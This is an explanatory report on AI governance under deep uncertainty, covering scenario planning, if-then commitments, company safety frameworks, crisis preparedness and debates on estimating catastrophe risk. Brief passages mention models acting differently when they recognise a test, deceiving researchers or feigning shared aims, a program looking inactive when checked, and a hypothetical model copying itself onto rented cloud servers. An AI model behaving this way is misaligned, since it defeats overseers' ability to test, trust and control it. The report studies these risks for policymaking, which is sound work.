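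Researchers have begun to search AI policies by computer, using substitutes for the missing model. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) searched among more than two billion possible combinations of 31 measures against political manipulation. A language model rewrote three short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force, and another model estimated how much less serious ordinary readers would find the harm. The search also took account of cost and public support. It selected a few cheap, popular measures when all three factors counted equally, and many measures when reducing harm came first. This method is useful for finding candidates for further study, but it cannot show that a policy is robust because it covers very few futures and measures only perceived harm.

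### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

A government can also plan a sequence of decisions instead of looking for one policy that suits every future. London's flood defences are a well-known example. The sea is rising, but nobody knows how fast over a century. Building for the worst case now may waste a lot of money, but the city may flood if the government waits too long.

The Environment Agency and its partners published a plan for this problem in 2012. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes it as a frontrunner of the "adaptive pathways" approach. The plan sets out several possible pathways, each a sequence of measures, and a procedure for switching between them as projections change. If engineers know roughly when a defence will stop being good enough, they can subtract the time needed to plan and build its replacement to find the latest date for a decision. Until then, they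 can monitor conditions and keep their options open.

According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, every five years officials check the condition of the defences, the number of people and homes at risk, and sea level projections. They revise the plan, which benefits 1.42 million people, every ten years. The first full review found that sea level rise had accelerated in recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster.

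The Environment Agency then brought several dates forward, which it lists in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It must now upgrade the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect London from tidal surges, by 2050 instead of 2065. It must decide by 2040 instead of 2050 whether to upgrade the barrier, replace it or take another option, and the chosen option must be working by 2070. The agency first favoured two options, but their economic advantage over the others has shrunk, so it is keeping all the options open. It also now expects planning the downstream upgrades to take 10 to 15 years instead of five.

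That last revision may be the most useful for AI policy, because people who intend to act later need to know how long acting will take. The agency had a century of sea level records and still underestimated its planning time. A government that has never licensed a frontier model or ordered a developer to shut one down could underestimate its own by a much wider margin.

AI also changes too fast for the Thames timetable. Five years at METR's latest rate would bring more than 16 doublings, so officials would need to review an AI plan every few months. Their measurements would also be less reliable than tide gauge readings, because some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Officials can delay a decision on the barrier without losing any options, but they would lose some for AI if developers published dangerous models' weights in the meantime.

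### Three policies in five futures

A government can have no rule for frontier AI, license it now, or pass a law that requires licensing once AI crosses a stated threshold. The following scores are invented.

| Policy | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 2 | 9 | 4 | −40 | 30 |
| Licensing now | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | −10 | 6 |
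| Law with a trigger | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | −15 | 5 |

Having no rule is best in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, but in Take-Off it scores 30 points less than licensing. Licensing has its largest regret, 6 points, in Slow Burn, where the danger it guards against never arrives. The trigger law's largest regret is 5 points, in Take-Off, because licensing starts later under it. The trigger law is therefore the best choice by minimax regret, although it is not the outright best policy in any of the five scenarios.

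This result is fragile. If the trigger fires late, perhaps because the tests miss a dangerous ability, the law's score in Take-Off could fall to −30. Its largest regret would then be 20, and licensing would be the better choice. Licensing becomes the better choice as soon as that score drops below −16, so even a slight delay is enough.

An analyst following Lempert and colleagues would redesign the law to fix this weakness. Parliament could add a date on which licensing starts even if the trigger has not been met, unless Parliament votes otherwise. Suppose this lowers the score by one point in both Slow Burn and Augmented Growth but keeps it at −15 in Take-Off even if the trigger fails. The largest regret would still be 5, and the law would no longer depend on officials noticing the danger in time.

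Leaving out scenarios can also change which policy looks best. If the government used only the health department's three futures, the largest regret would be 3 for licensing and 5 for the original trigger law, so the government would choose licensing. But licensing's one serious weakness is that it performs badly when AI progresses slowly, and none of the three futures covers that case. They suited the health department, which wanted to know how hospitals would cope with advanced AI, but they would bias a regulator towards acting early.

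### Missing futures

The choice of uncertainties has a similar effect. The UK's security axis combines the risk of AI escaping control with the risk of people using AI to do harm. An AI system that always obeys its user, even one who wants to start an epidemic, has no clear place on that axis.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa. A Canadian think tank and the office that supports the country's prime minister held it for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. The workshop's scenarios use different axes from the UK set: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In one scenario, a single actor controls a superintelligence, and the danger is global tyranny. The UK set has no equivalent, because the only AI in it that beats experts at almost everything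 is also out of control. A department that relied on the UK set would be less likely to ask what protects people from whoever controls a very capable AI.

Another gap is the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which AI becomes very capable but organisations adopt it slowly. The 2023 set included a similar scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. The office merged it into Take-Off, where adoption is 4, and now generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption. It acknowledges that the two could diverge, but none of the five scenarios shows what would happen if they did.

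The set also stops short of the worst case. In Take-Off, AI in 2030 has the means to cause severe harm, but a possible catastrophe appears only in the outlook to 2040. This is reasonable for a tool meant for every department, since most are not planning for a disaster, but a team responsible for emergencies would have to extend the scenario itself to cover the catastrophe.

### Does equal treatment hide a probability?

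The Government Office for Science leaves out likelihoods because it thinks nobody can calculate them under deep uncertainty. But the experts still made judgements of likelihood in 2023 when they removed implausible combinations, in effect giving them a probability near zero.

Treating every scenario equally can also amount to weighting them. Suppose an official averages the scores in the invented table. Licensing and the trigger law tie at 2.2, and having no rule scores −3. Although the futures covered stay the same, licensing moves ahead if she splits Take-Off into two versions, and the trigger law moves ahead if she splits Slow Burn instead. In the Ottawa set, three of the five scenarios contain superintelligence, while only one UK scenario has AI that beats experts at almost everything. Neither group meant these shares as probabilities, and the Ottawa organisers chose theirs to draw attention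 to neglected risks. But a reader who gives every scenario equal attention will treat the shares as if they were odds.

Counting the scenarios in which a policy does acceptably has the same problem, and it also doesn't show how badly a policy fails in the others. If a policy is acceptable when it scores within 5 points of the best, having no rule and requiring licensing are each acceptable in four scenarios out of five. But in the scenario where it fails, having no rule scores 30 points below the best, while licensing scores 6 points below the best in the scenario where it fails.

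Minimax regret avoids this difficulty, because adding a copy of a scenario changes nothing. But it gives a single extreme scenario a great deal of influence, however unlikely that scenario is. It may be better to bring in probabilities at the end. If the other four scenarios are equally likely, the trigger law has a higher average than licensing as long as the chance of Take-Off is below 20%. If the trigger fires late, that limit falls to about 6%. Having no rule is never the best of the three options. Officials who cannot agree on the probability of Take-Off may still agree on whether it is above or below 20%, much as they could with the break-even probabilities in cost-benefit analysis.

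The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* recommends that governments pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. The think tank has published ten AI scenarios of its own.

### Planning for AGI without a date

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply this way of thinking to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. By AGI they mainly mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the review's text under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked and revised it.

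They recommend treating AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible conflict over Taiwan. The planners prepare because the event is plausible and would be very serious, and they do not wait until everyone agrees on its probability. Their chapter on strategy ends with four principles:

- Take the shift towards earlier forecasts seriously, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it.
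- Accept that experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the matter, so waiting for consensus is not a workable plan.
- Give priority to investments that are useful in every scenario, such as technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, and monitoring.
- Match the timing of each response to its subject.

Under the last principle, officials should base security measures on what a model can demonstrably do, as shown by testing before release. They should support research continuously, whatever they believe about when AGI will arrive. They can tie help for workers to observed job losses, but they must arrange the funding and retraining programmes beforehand because these take years to set up. Sarma and colleagues also want officials to say openly which policies depend on assumptions about timing. For instance, strict near-term safety requirements assume that AGI is close, while a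 wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it is not.

The third principle resembles capability-based planning, which starts from what a government must be able to do in any crisis. It is sensible, but it shows how a search for robust policies can end in a bland compromise that few people oppose, such as hiring more experts. The Government Office for Science produced a similar list of "low regret" actions from its first scenarios: reduce bias in AI, teach people to use it safely, and cooperate more with other countries. None of these actions settles whether to license frontier models, which would be right in some futures but costly in others.

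Such investments look robust because they help in most futures, but they could fail in the most dangerous one, where AGI arrives soon. Sarma and colleagues accept that if it arrives within a few years, as some heads of AI companies expect, many of the preparations will not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should start at once and prioritize what they can do quickly.

They also want governments to name triggers, events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against automatic responses. AI has already reached milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, such as passing professional exams, and no single one changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them, and the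 right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Under this approach, officials would meet to decide what to do after AI had crossed a threshold. In the invented example, a delay at that stage could lower the trigger law's score in Take-Off from −15 to −30.

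## Prepare triggers and crisis responses in advance

Officials who meet only after AI has crossed a threshold may spend weeks arguing about whether it has and what to do. They can settle much of this beforehand with an if-then commitment, a rule that a stated measure takes effect once AI crosses a stated threshold. The rule also needs a test of whether a model has reached the threshold and someone with the authority to decide that it has. Before a crisis, governments must build the capabilities they need to respond, such as the ability to detect an incident or order a shutdown.

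### Karnofsky's tripwire

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, gives an example in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His "tripwire" is a model's ability to give an attacker a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model can do this, its developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such help. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development when a model nears the tripwire.

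The ideal test would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with novices who had no model, but nobody can run it safely. Researchers can use a harmless substitute that is similarly hard to make, but such trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the AI to see where novices need the most help, and then write short questions about those steps. In 2024 most tests were simple questions about chemistry and biology. Answering them is easier than guiding an attacker, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous.

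Karnofsky hoped that people who disagree about how close the danger is could accept the same rule. Those who expect the ability within a year would get safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive would expect to pay for little more than testing. He accepts that the approach works badly for harms that build up through many small incidents.

### What companies promised and what they changed

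When Karnofsky wrote, three developers had published detailed frameworks. OpenAI said it would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would stop developing it if that risk was "critical". Anthropic defined safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Google DeepMind named critical capability levels but chose the safeguards case by case.

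The companies also decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind uses internal councils, and OpenAI has an advisory group that reports to the company's leaders and a board committee.

The frameworks have had some effect. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it rated the product "high" for biological risk and applied the safeguards it had planned for that level. Axios notes that "high" is one step below the level at which OpenAI considers a model unsafe to release.

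Companies have also weakened their commitments. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) records Anthropic's promise to pause training or deployment if a model reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic changed that promise in February 2026. According to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues' *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), any slowdown now depends on whether rivals take verifiable measures. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

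Karnofsky himself had suggested escape clauses like these. A company that pauses alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival, leaving the world no safer. But if every developer promises to slow down only when the others do, nobody has to slow down until someone can check what they are all doing. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty between states that would take effect when tests find a forbidden ability. Each signatory would then have a reason to check on the others. The danger is that countries race up to that threshold and then cannot stop.

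### What SB 53 and the EU code require

California's SB 53 has required such frameworks since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish its thresholds for identifying catastrophic abilities, how it tests for them and how it will respond. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework.

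SB 53 leaves the threshold, the test and the measure to the developer. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. The code covers four risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a signatory defines tiers based on what a model can do, estimates when its models will reach the next tier, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and usually has to bring in outside evaluators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order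 them to withdraw a model.

The EU's approach is stronger because a regulator sees the evidence and can overrule the developer. However, each developer still defines its own tiers, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Karnofsky thought regulators might have mature practices to build on by about 2026. Mengesha and colleagues report that published thresholds still differ substantially, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

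### A waiting period for AI that helps build AI

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a trigger that does not depend on finding a dangerous ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He rejects a pause in AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

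Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a model much stronger than earlier ones would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait would apply without proof that the model was dangerous, though someone would still have to judge whether it was much stronger.

Such a wait matters more as AI research speeds up. If each generation takes a year to build, 90 days is a modest delay. But if each AI could build a better successor in a week, there could be 52 generations in a year with no wait, about 17 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait.

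Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between this and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei says the wait may get longer. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

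*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The delay therefore looks somewhat like an if-then commitment, and it led to real security improvements. But Anthropic chose how long to wait and could shorten the delay.

| Rule | Threshold | Test | Measure | Who decides |
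|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example | A model gives a novice a substantial chance of making a weapon of mass destruction | Trials with novices, or easier substitutes | Secure the model and block misuse, or pause | The company at first, later auditors and regulators |
| SB 53 | The company sets it | The company chooses it | The company chooses and publishes it | The company, but the state can fine it for breaking its framework |
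| EU code | The company sets tiers for four named risks | Evaluations, usually with outsiders | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or do not go ahead | The company, but the European Commission can overrule it |
| Amodei's proposal | A model is much stronger than earlier ones | A comparison with earlier models | Wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next | A law would set the rule |

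Many people object to letting companies set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would give the US government that role.

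### Disputed thresholds and missed crossings

People may not accept a threshold once AI has reached it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a rule written in 2020 that would pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so the post argues that companies should pause. Others could reply that the rule was badly written, because a model that deceives researchers in an experiment may be unable to do much harm.

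Uncertainty about where the danger begins also makes cooperation harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites climate experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When they don't know how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and want to cooperate. Each doubts that the others will pay enough, so paying seems pointless. AI developers who disagree about which abilities are dangerous have a similar reason not to slow down.

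Tests can also miss that a model has crossed a threshold, even if the model does not recognise that it is being tested. A model that seems harmless may become dangerous when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it better tools. Tests can raise false alarms too, because a model can do well by memorising similar questions without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

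Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer, so that the measure takes effect when tests suggest the danger is near. How large the buffer should be depends on how fast AI improves and how long the safeguards take to prepare. Suppose researchers could measure a dangerous ability on a single scale, that it doubles every D months, and that the safeguards take L months. The trigger should then be no higher than

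dangerous level × 2^(−L/D)

If the safeguards take six months and the ability doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger should be a little under a third of the dangerous level, or about a tenth if the safeguards take a year. Real abilities are hard to measure on one scale, but the calculation shows why slow preparation requires an early trigger. An early trigger will also flag many harmless models, and Mengesha warns that false alarms make a threshold less credible and lead to pressure to relax it.

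### Britain's reasonable worst case

Even a trigger that works perfectly only starts a response. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Mengesha and colleagues ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult, and what legal power it would use to stop the model. Company frameworks cannot answer these questions, because a developer's thresholds trigger only its own measures. Governments elsewhere face the same problem. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds signs that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes.

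For familiar emergencies, British officials plan around a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of a risk once highly unlikely ones are excluded. For floods, they might assume a very bad winter but not record levels on every river at once. They estimate how likely this version is and how much harm it would do, and departments use it to decide what they need. This keeps preparations affordable but can leave a country ready for the wrong version of a danger, as Britain was when Covid-19 arrived.

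Mengesha and colleagues report that the national assessment behind the UK's public risk register excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. They cite sources from 2018 and 2021. The government has since extended the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept it at two years for malicious attacks.

These limits leave out novel AI risks, perhaps mainly because officials need a likelihood they can defend, and they don't have one for an event without precedent. The numbers themselves may be a smaller obstacle. At METR's latest rate, the tasks AI can complete would become about a hundred times longer in two years, and many forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above one in 100,000 a year. The register also classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure on society, rather than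 an acute risk that could cause a sudden emergency.

### Planning from response capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues apply capability-based planning to AI without first ranking the dangers by likelihood. The UK already plans this way for other emergencies, and in 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities. But according to the paper, the UK has no suitable set of AI scenarios for such an assessment.

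The choice of scenarios can bias a plan. When the US government drew up a list of response capabilities in the 2000s, 12 of its 15 planning scenarios concerned terrorism, so the list focused heavily on stopping terrorists. To avoid a similar bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose three yes-or-no questions for each of four threat classes and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. If several fitted, they took the most severe. Three questions give eight combinations per class, or 32 in total, though the paper counts 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

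The last column below shows how often a scenario called for a response capability that a competent government could not improvise in time.

| Threat class | Questions that define the eight combinations | Needs advance preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI recursively improved itself? | 62% |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? | 57% |
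| AI and biological threats | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? Do only a few actors have the AI? | 38% |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have the AI? Does the AI act without human approval? | 36% |

They then listed 65 response capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as "contain" and "deployment". They had time to rate only 13, none of them more than twice. For each scenario, the raters asked whether the response capability would apply, whether a government could improvise it, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. From these ratings, they worked out what a government should prioritise under five decision rules:

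- No regret: it helps at least partly, without severe side effects.
- Decisive only: it changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects.
- Do no harm: it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort.
- No substitute: it helps at least partly, and the response fails without it.
- Worst case: the same as the previous rule, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence.

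Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules, so a government could start with coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. The high ranking is somewhat unsurprising, since coordination is broad enough to help in almost any crisis and has few side effects. But it rarely ends a crisis. Under the "decisive only" rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model ranked first with 32%.

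The pilot's most worrying result is that 12 of the 13 rated response capabilities were indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios. If each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work at the same time only 28% of the time. A government that fills half the gaps might therefore be hardly any safer in these scenarios. Far fewer capabilities were indispensable in the biological scenarios, so partial preparation would help more there.

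Mengesha and colleagues caution against relying on the exact rankings. They assigned the ratings themselves, and their ratings for things no state has ever done are informed guesses. Their scenarios, like the UK's, carry a hidden weighting, and they fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. The method shows what a competent government would need but doesn't assess what any particular government has. It also doesn't specify when to act, so a government would still have to write the triggers.

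Their first practical recommendation, which does not depend on the rankings, is that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which contacts they have with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. They cite research by the London think tank Chatham House, which found that governments built such networks only once the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 were under way.

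In a separate paper, Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies file their if-then plans for a shared set of scenarios. They could then see where their plans conflict. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger is met. But he expects resistance, because vague plans leave companies more room to negotiate and change course.

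### What experts thought governments could do

Some response capabilities need new laws, and experts have doubted that Washington will pass them. In a RAND study that used the Delphi method, 24 US experts judged 11 categories of measures over three rounds in January and February 2025 and became more sceptical about the feasibility of most (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*).

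The experts thought the most promising measures were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors last. They also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest working on what states, companies and non-profits can do without the federal government, including legal protection for researchers who look for dangers.

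By the time RAND published the study in March 2026, California had required large developers to disclose their plans, which supports the study's advice to look to the states. But Anthropic had weakened its voluntary promise to pause, which counts against relying on voluntary standards. The ratings reflect the politics of early 2025. An audit law that seemed unrealistic then might become realistic after a disaster, and officials will write a better one if they have already prepared a draft.

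### Rehearsing a crisis

Governments can find weaknesses in their plans through tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated emergency. In June 2024 a US cybersecurity agency held one with AI companies at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) calls it the first of its kind. Participants said that an attack on an AI system would need a different response from an ordinary hack.

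RAND ran a more extreme exercise four times, in which participants acted as the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. For instance, retaliating against China would make it harder to get China's help in shutting down a rogue agent. Many participants thought current response capabilities were insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. Participants prioritized faster analysis of attacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan written in advance.

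AI companies are rehearsing too, partly for political reasons. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for the public reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

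According to Curi, the planning is mainly about educating members of Congress, because companies want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. Legislators will need technical advice in a crisis, but they should not get all of it from companies whose products may have caused the harm. The US military has a similar problem. AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes contracts for AI companies to supply exercises on the risks of future models. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, disputes the contracts' claim that the companies are especially good at forecasting such risks.

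### Emergency powers

Some of the powers that could stop a dangerous AI system would also be easy to abuse. A minister who can order cloud companies to shut down a model could use that power against a political opponent or a critical news site and say the evidence was secret. A government preparing for a loss of control could therefore make a concentration of power more likely. Mengesha and colleagues score side effects separately from effectiveness because a response can be both very effective and very harmful.

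Governments have misused emergency powers and kept them for too long. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency to fight terrorism. Within weeks, officials used it to put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest during a UN summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and when it ended after almost two years, a new law made some of the powers permanent.

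How long emergency powers last depends largely on what happens if legislators do nothing. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. In the United States, a president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress can end one against the president's wishes only with enough votes to override a veto. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

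A law for AI emergencies could follow the British example. It could list the orders a minister may give, require independent confirmation that a model has crossed the threshold, and make every order expire unless parliament renews it. Confirmation takes time, so the minister might need to act without it for the first day or two. A fixed threshold would also give a court a clear test to apply.

The danger of abuse remains without such a law, because a government will use whatever powers it already has, as the US administration did with export controls in June 2026.

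## Can the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated?

Before ministers use an emergency power or write a trigger, they have to decide how seriously to take a danger that has never occurred. The five positions disagree about whether a probability can help them. Expected-value reasoning needs at least a range that shows which side of a break-even point the danger falls on. Maximin uses no probabilities, but Gardiner's version requires a threat to be realistic, which is hard to judge without a rough idea of how likely it is. People who would wait for evidence think an unreliable number doesn't justify restricting anyone. If officials could get a usable estimate, they would have little reason to follow maximin, and a high estimate would make waiting harder to defend.

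### No precedent, theory or track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the essay that Tokson answered, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic. Most risk estimates rest on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer uses past drivers, and choosing a different group of them might change its estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge whether superintelligent AI will be developed or escape control.

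A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this comparison is much less reliable than the physics of asteroids and is irrelevant to whether people would lose control of such an AI.

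When a forecaster has neither precedents nor a theory, her track record is not enough reason to trust her estimates of very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If they answer different questions, drawn from the whole range of probabilities, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster scored better, and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore overstate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold without it showing in her scores.

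The error is hard to see in those scores because so few of the questions concern rare events. A tester could instead look only at events that a forecaster called 1% likely. If none of 300 unrelated events happens, her estimates are probably too high, since correct estimates of 1% would give that result only about 5% of the time. But a forecaster who passed this test might still be wrong about AI, so the reference class problem remains.

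Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the forecasts might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. But they also say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain.

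### Multiplying the steps

Tokson accepts that extinction by AI is unprecedented but argues that the steps leading to it have precedents. People would have to develop AI more capable than themselves, its goals would have to conflict with human interests, and it would have to displace people as more capable species have displaced others. For the first step, he points to AI's victories at chess and Go and the rapid growth of its abilities. For the second, he cites a program that learned to sort data by deleting it and another that learned to look inactive when researchers were checking. For the third, he notes that since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

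Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss animal extinctions because they tell us nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligence. Tokson uses them only to judge what might happen afterwards, so this objection does not defeat his argument. His method amounts to

P(extinction) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

where A, B and C are the three steps. The formula is correct, but people can easily misapply it by estimating each step on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, there is a 90% chance that its goals conflict with ours and then a 50% chance of extinction. If it is easy, the chances are 10% and 2%. Averaging each step separately gives 50% and 26%, which multiply to 13%. The right answer is about 23%, because a conflict of goals is itself a sign that control is hard.

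Multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. Someone who puts the three steps at 50%, 20% and 10% will get 1%. But if reasonable people could put the first from 30% to 80%, the second from 5% to 50% and the third from 1% to 40%, the result could be anything from 0.015% to 16%. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster. Two people can use it to find out which step they disagree about, but with ranges this wide, a minister could not use it to judge whether the risk is negligible or enormous.

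### Does every decision imply a probability?

Phillips-Robins thinks officials always act on implicit probabilities. He draws partly on the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that we may treat people as if they gave every event a numerical probability. A New Yorker wouldn't take the subway to work unless she thought the chance of a terrorist attack on it that day was tiny, even if she says nobody can know that chance. By the same reasoning, a minister who does nothing about AI is betting that the drawbacks of acting outweigh the benefits.

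John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King say the same of catastrophic pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots", which they think people can discuss only through stories. The social theorist Jon Elster points out that a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he doubts that anyone would act on it.

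The "Dutch book" argument is meant to show that refusing to assign probabilities is irrational. Suppose a woman pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2050, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whatever happens. She can rule out guaranteed losses like this only if her bets follow the laws of probability.

The argument shows that a person's odds should be consistent, not that they are accurate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% is as safe from a Dutch book as someone who puts it at 40%. So is someone who would buy the first ticket for 5 cents or sell it for 40 cents, but refuses to trade at any price in between. Phillips-Robins replies that a policymaker cannot refuse, because doing nothing is also a choice.

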